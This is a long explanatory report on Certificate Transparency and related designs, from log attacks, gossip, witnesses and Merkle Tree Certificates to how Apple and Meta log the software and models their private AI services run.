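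Cloudflare runs CT logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but it did not learn of Fina's certificates until September 2025, after someone had posted about three of them on a public mailing list. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that its alert system had failed to handle certificates for IP addresses. It also had not turned alerts on for all its domains, because it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review every alert.

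Fina said that it made the certificates during internal tests, that an employee entered the wrong address, and that the private keys never left its control. There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. But Microsoft had trusted such certificates for 18 months, and outsiders still have only Fina's word about the keys.

### How reliable are the monitors?

Both owners could have used a monitoring service, but those services miss certificates too. Li, Lin and colleagues tested five third-party monitors in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019). They analysed 88 public logs and asked the monitors for the certificates of 6,000 websites, chosen from a list of the million most popular. The study covered 3,000,431 certificates, an average of 500 per site.

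None of the five monitors reliably returned every certificate for a domain. For some domains, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. A browser could therefore accept a false certificate recorded in a well-run log without the domain owner's monitor reporting it.

The study also looked at whether owners could read the logs themselves instead of using these services. The smallest set of logs an owner would have had to follow was growing by an average of five million records, or 28.29 GB, a day. That is about 58 records a second, nearly all irrelevant to any particular owner. A small business could not realistically read them all.

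*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study, suggests that monitors still have faults. The researchers built a program that sends the same queries to several monitors and compares their answers. Over 52 days, it compared six monitors on about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates and found 14 possible design or implementation problems. This method is good at finding certificates that only some of the monitors miss, but it cannot find those that all six miss.

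This will probably get harder as the number of certificates grows. A site that replaces its certificate every 47 days needs about four times as many as one that does so every 200 days, and each renewal can set off an alert. Owners can reduce unnecessary alerts by having their software compare each new log entry with a list of the keys they have generated. But large companies with many suppliers may not have such a list, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a specialist can fall behind.

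### Recording, noticing and preventing

CT has been most dependable at recording certificates, because browsers enforce logging automatically. Even the people who intercepted jabber.ru's traffic left entries in the logs. The gaps are mostly in software that does not require logging.

Certificate Transparency relies on people to notice problems, so the delays in these cases vary. Google found Symantec's precertificate in days because it was watching for its own name and knew which certificates were legitimate. The operator of jabber.ru also knew which certificates were legitimate but was not watching the logs. Many people could see eMudhra's certificates, but they were looking for suspicious names, and the fault was in the keys. An open record allows a stranger like Wayne to find a problem that the responsible company has missed, but it does not make a quick discovery likely.

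Certificate Transparency is even weaker at prevention. The hijackers of .gh needed about 90 minutes to collect most of their certificates, and Google learned of the attack at least six days later. Blocking and revocation limit the damage after that, but they cannot recover a password that somebody has already typed into a false site. The logs may also deter some attackers, because a false certificate leaves a permanent public record, but it is hard to tell how many, since deterred attacks leave no evidence. The risk of exposure evidently did not deter the people behind the 2026 hijacks.

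CT's designers once considered a waiting period. If they had included one of two weeks, Google could probably have stopped the certificates for its own domains in September 2026 before anyone used them. The delay would not have helped the owners of jabber.ru or 1.1.1.1, who had months to object but never checked the logs.

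## What stops a log from lying?

When Google told Chrome's users that nobody had used eMudhra's weak keys against them, it relied on the logs to have published every certificate for which they had issued an SCT. A browser cannot check this, because it receives only a log's signature, which it accepts much as browsers in 2011 accepted the signature of any trusted CA. A log's operator is therefore an authority too, and a dishonest operator could abuse that position in two ways.

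The easier way for a log to lie is to sign an SCT for a false certificate and never add the certificate to the tree. Treitz and Künnemann call this an omission attack. A monitor can read the whole log and recompute every hash without finding anything wrong, because nothing in the log shows that the SCT exists. Usually only the victim's browser has the SCT, and browsers don't request inclusion proofs.

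If browsers did ask, the operator could use a split view instead, which means keeping two histories and showing each to a different audience.

### One log, two histories

Suppose a log contains three ordinary certificates, numbered 0 to 2, and its operator wants to help someone impersonate example.com. The operator prepares two versions of entry 3 and signs a tree head for each:

| | Shown to the victim's browser | Shown to example.com's monitor |
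|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 2 | Three ordinary certificates | The same three |
| Entry 3 | False certificate for example.com | Genuine certificate for another site |
| Signed root for four entries | X | Y |
| Inclusion proof for entry 3 | Passes against X | Passes against Y |
| Consistency proof from the three-entry root | Passes | Passes |

Every check passes because each reader is checking a properly built tree. The false certificate is in the tree with root X. Both trees start with the same three entries, so both are valid extensions of any tree head the readers saved earlier. The monitor could download all four entries in its tree, recompute the root, and get Y.

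From then on, every tree head the operator shows the victim must extend X, and every one it shows the monitor must extend Y, because no consistency proof can connect the two branches. If the victim and the monitor ever compare tree heads, they will find two different roots for a log of four entries, both signed by the log.

The operator also has to know whether a browser or a monitor is asking. This would be easy at present, since a browser would ask about one certificate while a monitor downloads everything. Treitz and Künnemann suggest that monitors could imitate browsers by requesting a proof for each certificate they know of, but existing monitors do not do this.

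### Who gets the blame?

Treitz and Künnemann used a formal model to study whether the evidence identifies the culprits after a browser has accepted a false certificate. The attacker in their model can read, block and forge network messages and take over CAs, logs and monitors, but cannot break signatures or hashes. They wrote rules for assigning blame, which have to identify everyone responsible and nobody innocent. They then looked for cases where the rules fail, using Tamarin, the program that found the attacks on the ordinary certificate system. An earlier analysis by other researchers had required only that at least one responsible party could be identified.

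CT passes this test if the logs are honest and an honest monitor knows which certificates are genuine. The monitor finds the false certificate, and the signatures on it identify the CA. If a log is dishonest, CT fails because the log hides the entry, the monitor finds nothing, and neither the CA nor the log gets the blame.

The positive result is an upper limit on what CT achieves in practice. It covers only certificates that somebody checks, and jabber.ru's administrators were not checking. The model also leaves out revocation. It assumes that Merkle proofs work perfectly, which seems safe.

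The analysis also shows how an attacker could frame an honest log. If a monitor asks for an inclusion proof over an unprotected connection, the attacker could replay an answer from before the log added the certificate, and the log would seem to have broken its promise. Anyone reading the log therefore needs a secure connection to it. Their software needs the logs' keys built in, because they cannot rely on the certificate system they are checking.

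### Two signatures from a small pool

The browser makers' main defence is to require SCTs from two different operators, since a single honest log would publish the false certificate. But each extra SCT makes every certificate larger, and few organisations want to run a log.

Treitz and Künnemann count seven or eight trusted operators, depending on the browser. If a browser requires SCTs from *n* operators out of a pool of *N*, the arrangement is safe as long as at least

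*N* − (*n* − 1)

of them are honest. With *n* = 2, that means six out of seven or seven out of eight. The attacker chooses which logs to use, so any two dishonest operators are enough, and a pool of seven contains 21 possible pairs. Adding operators to the pool actually makes it easier to find two willing ones, unless browsers also require more SCTs. The pools are nearly the same for all the major browsers, so a pair that can deceive Chrome can probably deceive Safari and Firefox too.

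This is still much better than relying on the CAs alone, because an attacker who used to need only one corrupt CA out of hundreds now needs two corrupt log operators as well.

In May 2020 an intruder broke into CT2, a log run by the CA DigiCert, through a recently disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing large numbers of servers. On 3 May, Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, told other log operators and browser makers that the intruder had gained access the evening before to the key for signing SCTs. The intruder did not seem to have noticed the key and was using the servers to run other services. DigiCert (2020) said more cautiously the next day that the key "may have been exposed". The company stopped the log from accepting new entries and warned that any SCT dated after the break-in was suspect.

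The date on an SCT is a weak test of whether it was issued before the break-in, because whoever has the key can write any date. Checking the tree is safer, since a genuine SCT from before the break-in should have a matching entry there.

Chrome retired DigiCert's CT2 log. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome cannot tell whether a log's misbehaviour is accidental or intentional, which is why its policy requires several SCTs. *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* (Böck) points out that every certificate with an SCT from CT2 also had one from an unaffected log. A thief with the CT2 key would still have needed a false certificate from a CA and, under Chrome's rules at the time, an SCT from one of Google's own logs.

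Another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, failed in June 2021 without any intrusion. One bit changed in the stored hash of a single entry, out of more than 65 million, probably because of a hardware error. The log then signed a tree head based on the wrong hash. Andrew Ayer, who had found Symantec's test certificates in 2017, noticed that the entries no longer produced the signed root. DigiCert could not repair the log, because correcting the hash would create a tree that contradicted a tree head it had already signed, and no certificate would ever match the wrong hash. DigiCert stopped adding entries and opened a replacement log.

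Monitors can therefore catch even a one-bit error in the tree, but they would not have noticed a missing certificate. Nobody seems to have caught an operator hiding a certificate on purpose. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an omission leaves little to find.

### Gossip and auditing

The two audiences of a split view would discover it as soon as they compared tree heads. An IETF draft that expired in 2018 proposed several ways for browsers, websites and monitors to do this, which it called gossip. Browsers can't easily exchange tree heads directly, because they have no standard way to contact each other and home routers often block incoming connections. An early version of gossip passed messages through websites, but browser makers have abandoned it. Gossip also fails if the attacker controls the victim's network and blocks the messages. An attacker could do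 this indefinitely to someone who always uses the same network.

The main reason to share tree heads is that they reveal little about a person's browsing. But they contain only hashes, which limits what a monitor can learn from them. In Treitz and Künnemann's model, a dishonest log shows the browser a tree containing a genuine certificate, then shows the monitor a tree without it. The monitor can prove that the log misbehaved, but it cannot tell whether a false certificate ever existed or, if one did, which CA issued it.

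Google's alternative is SCT auditing, in which Chrome users who have opted in send Google a random selection of the certificates and SCTs that their browsers receive. Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. If one is missing, Google has both the certificate, signed by the CA, and the SCT, which is the log's signed promise to include it.

If Chrome reports each connection with probability *p* and an attacker uses unlogged certificates on *n* connections, the chance that at least one report reaches Google is

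1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one intercepted connection exposes the attack, is one in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration. An attacker who intercepts ten connections then has about a 0.1% chance of being found out. One who intercepts 300,000, roughly the number of IP addresses in the DigiNotar case, is practically certain to be discovered. Sampling therefore protects well against mass interception but poorly against an attack on a few dissidents.

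Raising *p* would help, but Google learns from each report which site a user visited. This is presumably why Chrome asks for consent and reports only a sample. The same problem makes it hard to share the system among several auditors, because few users would want to send this data to all of them. Treitz and Künnemann found no such auditing in Firefox or Safari.

Google could also receive a false certificate and do nothing about it, and outsiders could not tell whether it had ever received the report. Treitz and Künnemann therefore added signed receipts to their model, so that a user could later prove that the auditor had been informed. This is only a sketch, and nobody has proposed it in detail. Their results for the different systems are:

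| System | Who must be honest for the blame to reach a guilty CA | Can an honest monitor identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes |
| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| SCT auditing with receipts | None of them | Yes |

The results for SCT auditing apply only to certificates that Chrome reports. Other connections have the same guarantee as with CT alone.

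### Witnesses

Gossip and auditing expose a dishonest log after the browser has accepted its signature, but witnesses can stop the browser from accepting it. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest tree head it has seen from each log. According to *tlog witness*, a specification from the open cryptography project C2SP, the log sends the witness each new tree head with a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new tree extends the old one and returns a timestamped signature. The log can then distribute the tree head with the witnesses' signatures, and a browser can check them without contacting anyone.

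In the example above, suppose an honest witness has already signed root Y. If the operator asks it to sign X as well, it will refuse, because no consistency proof leads from Y to X.

One witness could be dishonest, so a browser would require signatures from at least *t* out of *n*. To support two conflicting histories, the operator needs *t* signatures on each, or 2*t* altogether. An honest witness will sign only one history, while a dishonest one can sign both. With *d* dishonest witnesses, the operator can therefore collect at most *n* + *d* signatures, and the attack requires

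*d* ≥ 2*t* − *n*

With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, at least four must collude for the operator to get two conflicting histories accepted. Those four sign both histories, and the operator shows one history to three of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three, so each history gets seven signatures. With a threshold of five, no witness has to be dishonest, because the operator can show each history to a different half. The threshold should therefore be more than half the number of witnesses.

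Monitors can make the attack harder still. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, recommends that monitors check the tree heads of every witness that browsers trust, instead of accepting any sufficient set. One honest witness that had signed the victim's version would then reveal the split. In the example, all seven witnesses behind that version would have to be dishonest, not just four.

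A high threshold also makes failures more likely. With a threshold of seven out of ten, the log can keep working while three witnesses are offline, but if browsers required all ten, one broken server would prevent the log from publishing anything they would accept. The witnesses need to be independent, since ten servers controlled by one company are no better than one.

Witnesses take few resources to run because they store so little, but this also means they never look at the entries. *tlog cosignature*, another C2SP specification, defines a witness's signature as a statement about the largest consistent tree the witness has seen at a given time. A log could get its witnesses' signatures and then refuse to show anyone entry 3. Monitors would know the entry existed, but not what was in it.

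Sigsum, a design for logging the checksums of signed software, sets a useful standard for the security of the whole system. A monitor must be able to discover every signed checksum that a user's software would accept, even when an attacker has the log's key and servers. Witnesses matter most when a log has only one operator, which would probably be the case if an AI company ran a log for its own software.

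Today's browsers could not use witnesses even if the logs had them, because witnesses sign tree heads and browsers check only SCTs. A log can issue an SCT without adding anything to its tree.

### From a promise to a proof

Engineers are now replacing the SCT in stages. Newer logs, such as those Let's Encrypt has moved to, publish their trees as sets of small files called tiles. Readers compute proofs from the tiles, whereas under the older interface the log's server computed a proof for each request. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web servers and caches can deliver it with little work. These logs also give each entry its place in the tree before they return the SCT, which removes most of the delay that once made inclusion proofs impractical, but browsers still check only the SCT's signature.

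Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) would go much further. Today a CA signs a certificate and other organisations log it. With an MTC, the CA keeps the log, and the certificate is a proof that an entry is in it. Benjamin and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls example.com, as it does now.
2. It adds an entry with the domain name, the dates and a hash of the site's public key to its own append-only log.
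3. Every few seconds, it signs the new state of the log. This signature makes it responsible for every entry, so it cannot later deny having issued one.
4. It sends the new state to other organisations, known as cosigners, which check that the log is still append-only and add their own signatures.
5. It combines the site's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures into a certificate and gives it to example.com.

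The CA and the cosigners sign each new batch of entries as well as the state of the whole log. A certificate's proof only has to lead to its own batch, so it stays short. The browser recomputes the batch's hash from the certificate and checks the signatures on that hash. The CA cannot assemble a working certificate until its entry is in the tree, which rules out the kind of omission that SCTs allow.

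A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures that certificates use now, and the immediate reason for the change is that the replacements are much bigger. ML-DSA, one of the newer US post-quantum standards, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the most compact ones in use today. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, though not in the newer US standards.

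The next table shows how much data a server would have to send to prove that its certificate is genuine and publicly logged. It leaves out the site's own key and the certificates of intermediate CAs.

| Method | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Today's certificates | CA's signature and two SCTs | 192 |
| The same with ML-DSA | CA's signature and two SCTs | 7,260 |
| Standalone MTC | Two signatures and 12 hashes | 5,224 |
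| Landmark MTC | 23 hashes | 736 |

The MTC figures assume a CA about as large as Let's Encrypt whose certificates last seven days. A standalone MTC works as soon as the CA has collected the signatures. At one batch every two seconds, each batch has about 2,500 entries, and a proof needs 12 hashes.

A landmark MTC needs no signatures. About once an hour, the CA marks a point in its log as a landmark. Browser makers check the cosigners, and browsers then download the hashes for these points in the background. The server sends only a proof that leads to a hash the browser already has. This works only in an up-to-date browser, so the site keeps a standalone certificate for other browsers. With hourly landmarks, a browser stores about 11 kB of hashes for each CA.

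### Who would cosign?

Chrome plans to require signatures from the CA and from one mirror, a cosigner that keeps a public copy of the whole log and is run by a different organisation. Unlike a witness, an honest mirror will not sign for entries it cannot publish, so a CA cannot get a false certificate accepted and then pretend its log is offline.

DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, expects MTCs to provide about as much transparency as CT does today. This seems slightly optimistic, because a CA now needs the help of two log operators to hide a certificate, but under Chrome's plan it would need only one dishonest mirror. However, some CAs run trusted logs themselves, and those CAs already need only one outside accomplice. Chrome could require a second mirror, but that would add 2,420 bytes to every standalone certificate.

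CAs will have to run mirrors for each other, at least at first. DeBlasio explains that Chrome has struggled for years to find enough log capacity because operators have little to gain from running a log. CAs will have a reason to run mirrors, since they need them to sell certificates. They are also competitors, which should make some of them less willing to hide a rival's mistakes, although they share an interest in avoiding strict enforcement.

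Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says it will be "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". Every MTC does have to be in a tree, but the tree is public only if someone makes the CA publish it. Benjamin and colleagues allow software without transparency requirements to accept the CA's signature alone. If curl did this, an intruder with a CA's key could build a private tree and use it to attack curl's users, as with eMudhra's keys.

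The new design makes some failures easier to handle. DigiNotar could not revoke 198 false certificates because nobody knew their serial numbers. An MTC's serial number consists of the log's number and the entry's position, so a browser maker can block entries even if nobody has been able to read them. If a log breaks as Yeti 2022 did, the CA can start a new one without needing browsers to accept a new CA. This creates a small risk that a dishonest CA could issue certificates from a very high-numbered log that nobody is watching. Browsers can prevent this by accepting only a limited range of log numbers.

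Outsiders will lose some information, however. The logs will contain only hashes of the sites' public keys, so researchers looking for weak keys will have to collect the keys from elsewhere. CAs will also be able to delete entries some time after they expire, perhaps six months. Ayer's search in 2017 found test certificates from before June 2012, and a log with such a policy might already have deleted many of them.

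The CA will still decide whether the applicant controls the domain. Google is exploring a way to publish the evidence for each check so that anyone can repeat it. This could expose a careless CA, but it would not have helped much with the hijacks of .gh, .sl and .as, because the published evidence would have been the attackers' own DNS records.

### Chrome's timetable

Google and Cloudflare are testing MTCs on real traffic and back each one with an ordinary certificate as a safeguard. In the first quarter of 2027, Google plans to invite established CT log operators to help issue the first public MTCs. In the third quarter, it plans to open a new root program to other CAs. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires operators to replace their test keys before they join the real system.

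The specification had reached draft 08 by 1 November 2026 but was still unfinished, according to the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page, so some details could still change. Ristić (2026) reports in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that Chrome's draft policy allows MTCs to last up to 47 days, while Apple has announced a limit of seven. A site that renews a seven-day certificate after four days has only three days to fix a failed renewal.

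Even after the new certificates arrive, users will remain exposed to forged signatures until browsers stop accepting the older CAs altogether. Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026) explain in *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap* that an attacker with a quantum computer could work out the private key of any older CA the browser trusts and sign a certificate for example.com, even if the site had switched to MTCs. In the meantime, sites may be able to tell browsers to refuse the older kind of certificate, but this carries a risk of locking visitors out, similar to that of the pins sites once sent to browsers.

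## Which AI services already log what they run?

Apple and Meta run AI services in which a user's phone checks a server's software against a log before sending any data. The server has to prove which software it has loaded, and the phone refuses to connect if that software isn't in the log, much as a browser refuses a website whose certificate has no SCTs.

Both companies built these systems to protect privacy. Many AI models need more computing power than a phone has, and whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything it processes. This was a particular problem for WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, because a server needs the unencrypted text to summarise a chat. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) proposed a way to summarise chats without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to the messages.

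### How a distant machine proves what it has loaded

Engineers call this kind of proof remote attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read what is inside. In simplified form, the process has six steps:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret in each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from it, and the maker certifies the matching public key.
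2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. The server's software generates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
4. A phone that wants to connect sends a random number. The chip replies with a signed report.
5. The phone verifies the chip's signature, using the maker's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that the report contains its own random number and the right public key.
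6. The phone checks for evidence that the measurement is in the log. If it finds this, it encrypts the user's request so that only the TEE can read it.

The report in the fourth step has roughly this form:

report = sign(measurement ‖ hash(server's public key) ‖ random number, chip's private key)

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, and the hash of the public key ties the report to one connection.

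The log is necessary because a phone cannot determine from a hash whether the software is safe. The app could carry a list of approved hashes, but the company would write that list itself and have to update it whenever the servers changed. With a log, the company can change its software at any time, just as a CA can issue a certificate at any time, but every version that phones accept should have a log entry that outsiders can find.

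Chip makers are in a similar position to root CAs here. Anyone who extracts the private key from one chip can sign reports that appear to come from any software. Researchers have published cheap physical attacks on two older generations of AMD's server chips, as Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. In one case, the researchers extracted such keys. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not necessarily data centre staff.

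Attestation also identifies the software better than it identifies the machine. Anyone can buy a genuine AMD chip and load a genuine copy of Meta's software on it. SC Media UK reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a particular connection and found that none reliably stopped an attacker from diverting a user to another machine. The article lists Meta's system among those affected. Apple and Meta both log their approved hardware as well as their software to address the general problem.

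### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and laptops. The device asks for a set of available servers, checks each one's attestation against Apple's log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. The server answers the request and deletes the data.

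In the 2024 announcement, which a reader quoted on the forum of the German site ComputerBase, Apple promised to publish the software images of every production release and to record the measurements of all the code in an append-only log. Researchers can therefore download a release and check that it matches the log. Since October 2024 they have also been able to run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, modify and debug it, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so much of their work is analysing compiled programs.

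This access helps outsiders find faults, but a logged release can still be faulty. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes a weakness in Private Cloud Compute that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker in a privileged position on the network. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, Apple paid $150,000 to the outside researcher who reported it. Servers with the flaw would have passed attestation, because their software matched what Apple had published.

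Outsiders have also tested the production model, though not in a way Apple had planned. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and opened up non-public interfaces, which let them send their own queries to the model and measure its performance. They have published their testing tools. Tests like these are probably more informative about the model's behavior than a list of hashes, but a log could help show whether a sudden change in test results followed a new release.

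Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, describes the service's extension to Google's data centres. The new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions that Apple has signed, so Google should not be able to change what its machines run. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware approved for this part of the service. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation depends on chips from at least two independent makers.

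Apple said in June that the protections on Google's machines would be complete only by the end of a summer preview period. It promised to publish the binaries and, through its bug bounty programme, to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. An updated security guide was due later in the year.

Some parts of the system still require an ordinary audit. For example, a phone cannot check whether Apple's staff set up the servers properly before they went into service. Apple (2026) has published a report on its controls over that process from May 2025 to April 2026, with an opinion from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Audits of this kind can miss a lot, as the certificate industry found with Symantec's partners.

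### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated on 20 October 2026, gives the most detailed public account of how such a log works in daily use. Private Processing began with message summaries and writing suggestions. In May 2026 Meta added Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for whole conversations with an AI (PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*).

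A WhatsApp request first passes through a relay run by the network company Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. Meta's equipment then chooses a server without knowing who the user is. That server, called the orchestrator, runs in a TEE and forwards the request to other TEEs that run the models. The phone checks the orchestrator, and the orchestrator checks the other TEEs in much the same way.

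The measurement has several layers. AMD's processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. These contain the expected hash of the next layer, which includes a program called the attestation agent. The agent checks everything the server loads later, including models and prompts, and adds evidence that each item is in the log.

Meta logs five types of item, which it calls artifacts:

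| Artifact | What it is | Who can see the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | The compiled server software | Eligible researchers |
| Revocation lists | Artifacts that phones should no longer accept | Eligible researchers |
| Models | The numerical weights of the AI models | Private |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that Meta gives the models | Private |
| Authorised host identities | Certificates for the chips that Meta uses | Eligible researchers |

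Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but logs their hashes, so outsiders can see that it has registered a new version but not what the version contains. Meta says that no private artifact contains code. This is a sensible rule for privacy, because code determines where a message goes and who can read it. But it leaves outsiders unable to inspect the weights and system prompt, which largely determine the model's answers.

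Each kind of artifact has its own section of the log, called a namespace. The white paper lists 12 namespaces, including ones for the prompts, the language model, a list of trending topics, and the thresholds for "integrity checks". Meta generally uses "integrity" for its work against harmful content, so the last probably covers some of the service's safeguards. It isn't clear from the list of five types whether researchers can see the contents of that namespace.

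### Release, expiry and revocation

When Meta releases a new version of an artifact, it first archives a copy for researchers. It then sends the artifact's hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to the log and returns a signature. Meta stores the signature with the artifact, and the server later presents it to phones as proof that the artifact was logged.

Researchers may have to wait for a copy of the binary if a release fixes a flaw that is still secret. Meta withholds it until the companies involved are ready to disclose the flaw, typically within 90 days. The basic system image stays valid for only about three weeks, so a version could handle users' messages and expire before any outsider had examined it. Hess and colleagues call the standard that Meta has to meet "eventual transparency", which means that malicious code might run for a while, provided that somebody is likely to discover it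 eventually.

Without expiry dates, an insider could bring back an old version with publicly known flaws, and phones would accept it because it is in the log. Meta bases each artifact's expiry date on how often it expects to update that artifact. Models, which change irregularly, stay valid for months.

If Meta needs to withdraw something sooner, it adds the item to a single revocation list. It publishes the list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each copy lasts 24 hours, so a server that kept presenting an old copy could keep a withdrawn version usable for up to a day. Unlike the browsers that ignored a missing answer from a CA, phones won't accept the server without a valid list, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking it.

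### Cloudflare's simple log

Cloudflare timestamps each entry and gives it a sequential number, called an epoch. Researchers can fetch the latest epochs directly from Cloudflare. WhatsApp has Cloudflare's public key built in and rejects any server without Cloudflare's signatures. The signatures show that Cloudflare logged the hashes, but not that it examined the software.

In a footnote, Meta describes this as "a simple log maintained by a third party", not a Merkle tree. The phone therefore has a signature from one company rather than an inclusion proof like those described earlier. That signature is closer to an SCT, but browsers require SCTs from two companies. Elsewhere in the white paper, Meta still writes that the phone validates an "inclusion proof", although a security company that reviewed the system in 2025 had already told Meta that this wording was slightly misleading.

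The missing tree makes it harder to catch Cloudflare if it shows different histories to different readers. Hess and colleagues point out that nothing links one epoch to the next, so a researcher who joins late cannot confirm the log's history from its latest entry. Two readers would have to compare every epoch. The reviewers suggested that Cloudflare include the previous digest in each new one. If *D* is the log's digest and *T* is the new entry, then

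*D*ₓ₊₁ = SHA-256(*D*ₓ ‖ *T*ₓ₊₁)

Two readers with the same latest digest would then know they had the same history. For the longer term, the reviewers recommended a Merkle tree. Meta replied that an attack on the current system would require two companies to work together, and that future versions would allow cryptographic checks instead of trust in a third party. More than a year later, the footnote suggests this work is unfinished.

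Cloudflare and Fastly both have their contracts with Meta. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that neither company owes a contractual duty to WhatsApp's users, and conclude that users ultimately rely on the companies' fear of being found out. Cloudflare does have a reputation to protect, and there is no sign that it has misled anyone.

WhatsApp users can check the public log against an exported record of their requests, which includes the attestation report, Cloudflare's signature and the epoch. If a signed entry in that record were missing from the log, the user would have evidence against Cloudflare. But the export feature is off by default, and few people are likely to turn it on and make the comparison.

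Another weakness of the phone's check, which applies to Apple too, is that the company running the service also writes the software that does the checking. Browsers, by contrast, are mostly independent of the CAs whose certificates they check. Researchers can confirm that WhatsApp refuses unlogged servers, but its source code is not public, so they would have to analyse each new version of the app.

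### What two paid reviews found

Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing before its launch and let them publish their reports. One of them, Trail of Bits, spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess et al., 2025), lists 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. By the end of follow-up checks in May 2025, Meta had fully resolved 16 of them and partly resolved four.

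Six of the findings concern the log itself:

| Subject | Severity | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log separation | High | Phones did not check which of Meta's logs an entry came from | Fixed |
| Reproducible builds | High | Outsiders could not rebuild the server software from its source code | Partly fixed |
| File names | Low | The hash of a private artifact did not cover the names of its files | Not fixed |
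| Silent failure | Low | A server could start even if its check of a private artifact had failed | Fixed |
| Expiry | Informational | Evidence of logging never expired | Fixed |
| One honest party | Informational | Readers depended on Cloudflare to show everyone the same history | Not fixed |

The finding on log separation shows that a log can work correctly and still fail to protect anyone. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that few people were likely to watch. Phones accepted an entry from any of them, so an insider could have passed the phone's check using an entry in a test log, where researchers were unlikely to look. Meta fixed this by giving phones a list of trusted namespaces.

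The software also did not enforce its log check. If a model or prompt was missing from the log, the software recorded an error but kept running, and users could not have noticed. Meta changed the start-up sequence, and the reviewers' tests confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

Reproducible builds are harder. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same binary, which shows that nothing was added during compilation. Meta's builds were not reproducible, so a reviewer had to search compiled programs for tampering that might be as small as one changed instruction. Hess and colleagues thought that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never discover. In response, Meta introduced automatic builds that record where each component came from, and published more source code.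 These changes make it harder for one employee to act alone, but they don't let outsiders confirm that the running software matches the published code. Meta said only that it was working towards that.

The unresolved finding about file names matters more for control of the model than its low rating suggests. Meta hashed the contents of a private artifact's files but not their names, so two different arrangements of files could have the same hash. The name of a system prompt file can determine when the service uses it, so the log entry did not fully specify the model's instructions. Meta answered that private artifacts contain no code and that its internal reviews and access controls made abuse less likely. That is a reasonable answer about the privacy of messages, which Trail of Bits was hired to assess. The review's summary lists this finding as resolved, but the detailed results list it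 as unresolved.

The second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the system during the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and postponed one because of planned development. Bakos Lang and colleagues independently found that old system images never expired. They counted this among their three most notable findings, although Trail of Bits had rated it as informational.

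The NCC Group reviewers also examined the private artifacts and judged the system prompts suitable for their purpose. They noted that an open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote the summaries, and a second model, private to Meta, checked the results. At the time, Meta planned to show private artifacts to outside reviewers under non-disclosure agreements. The October 2026 white paper says that these artifacts "are kept private and are maintained internally", so it is unclear whether outside reviewers still see new versions.

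NCC Group concluded that if Meta secretly changed its software or the model to manipulate the output, attestation would expose the change. The hash would change, but outsiders could not tell from a private artifact's new hash whether the change was manipulation or a routine improvement. The reviewers seem to have recognised this problem, because they suggested that Meta deposit the private artifacts with a third party, which could show exactly what the servers had been running if a dispute arose later.

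Both reviews were unusually thorough, and Meta deserves credit for publishing reports with unresolved findings. But the reviews cover the code as of early 2025, when the service only summarised messages. Incognito Chat gives the model a much larger role, and the service can now also search the web.

### Google's system and the wider market

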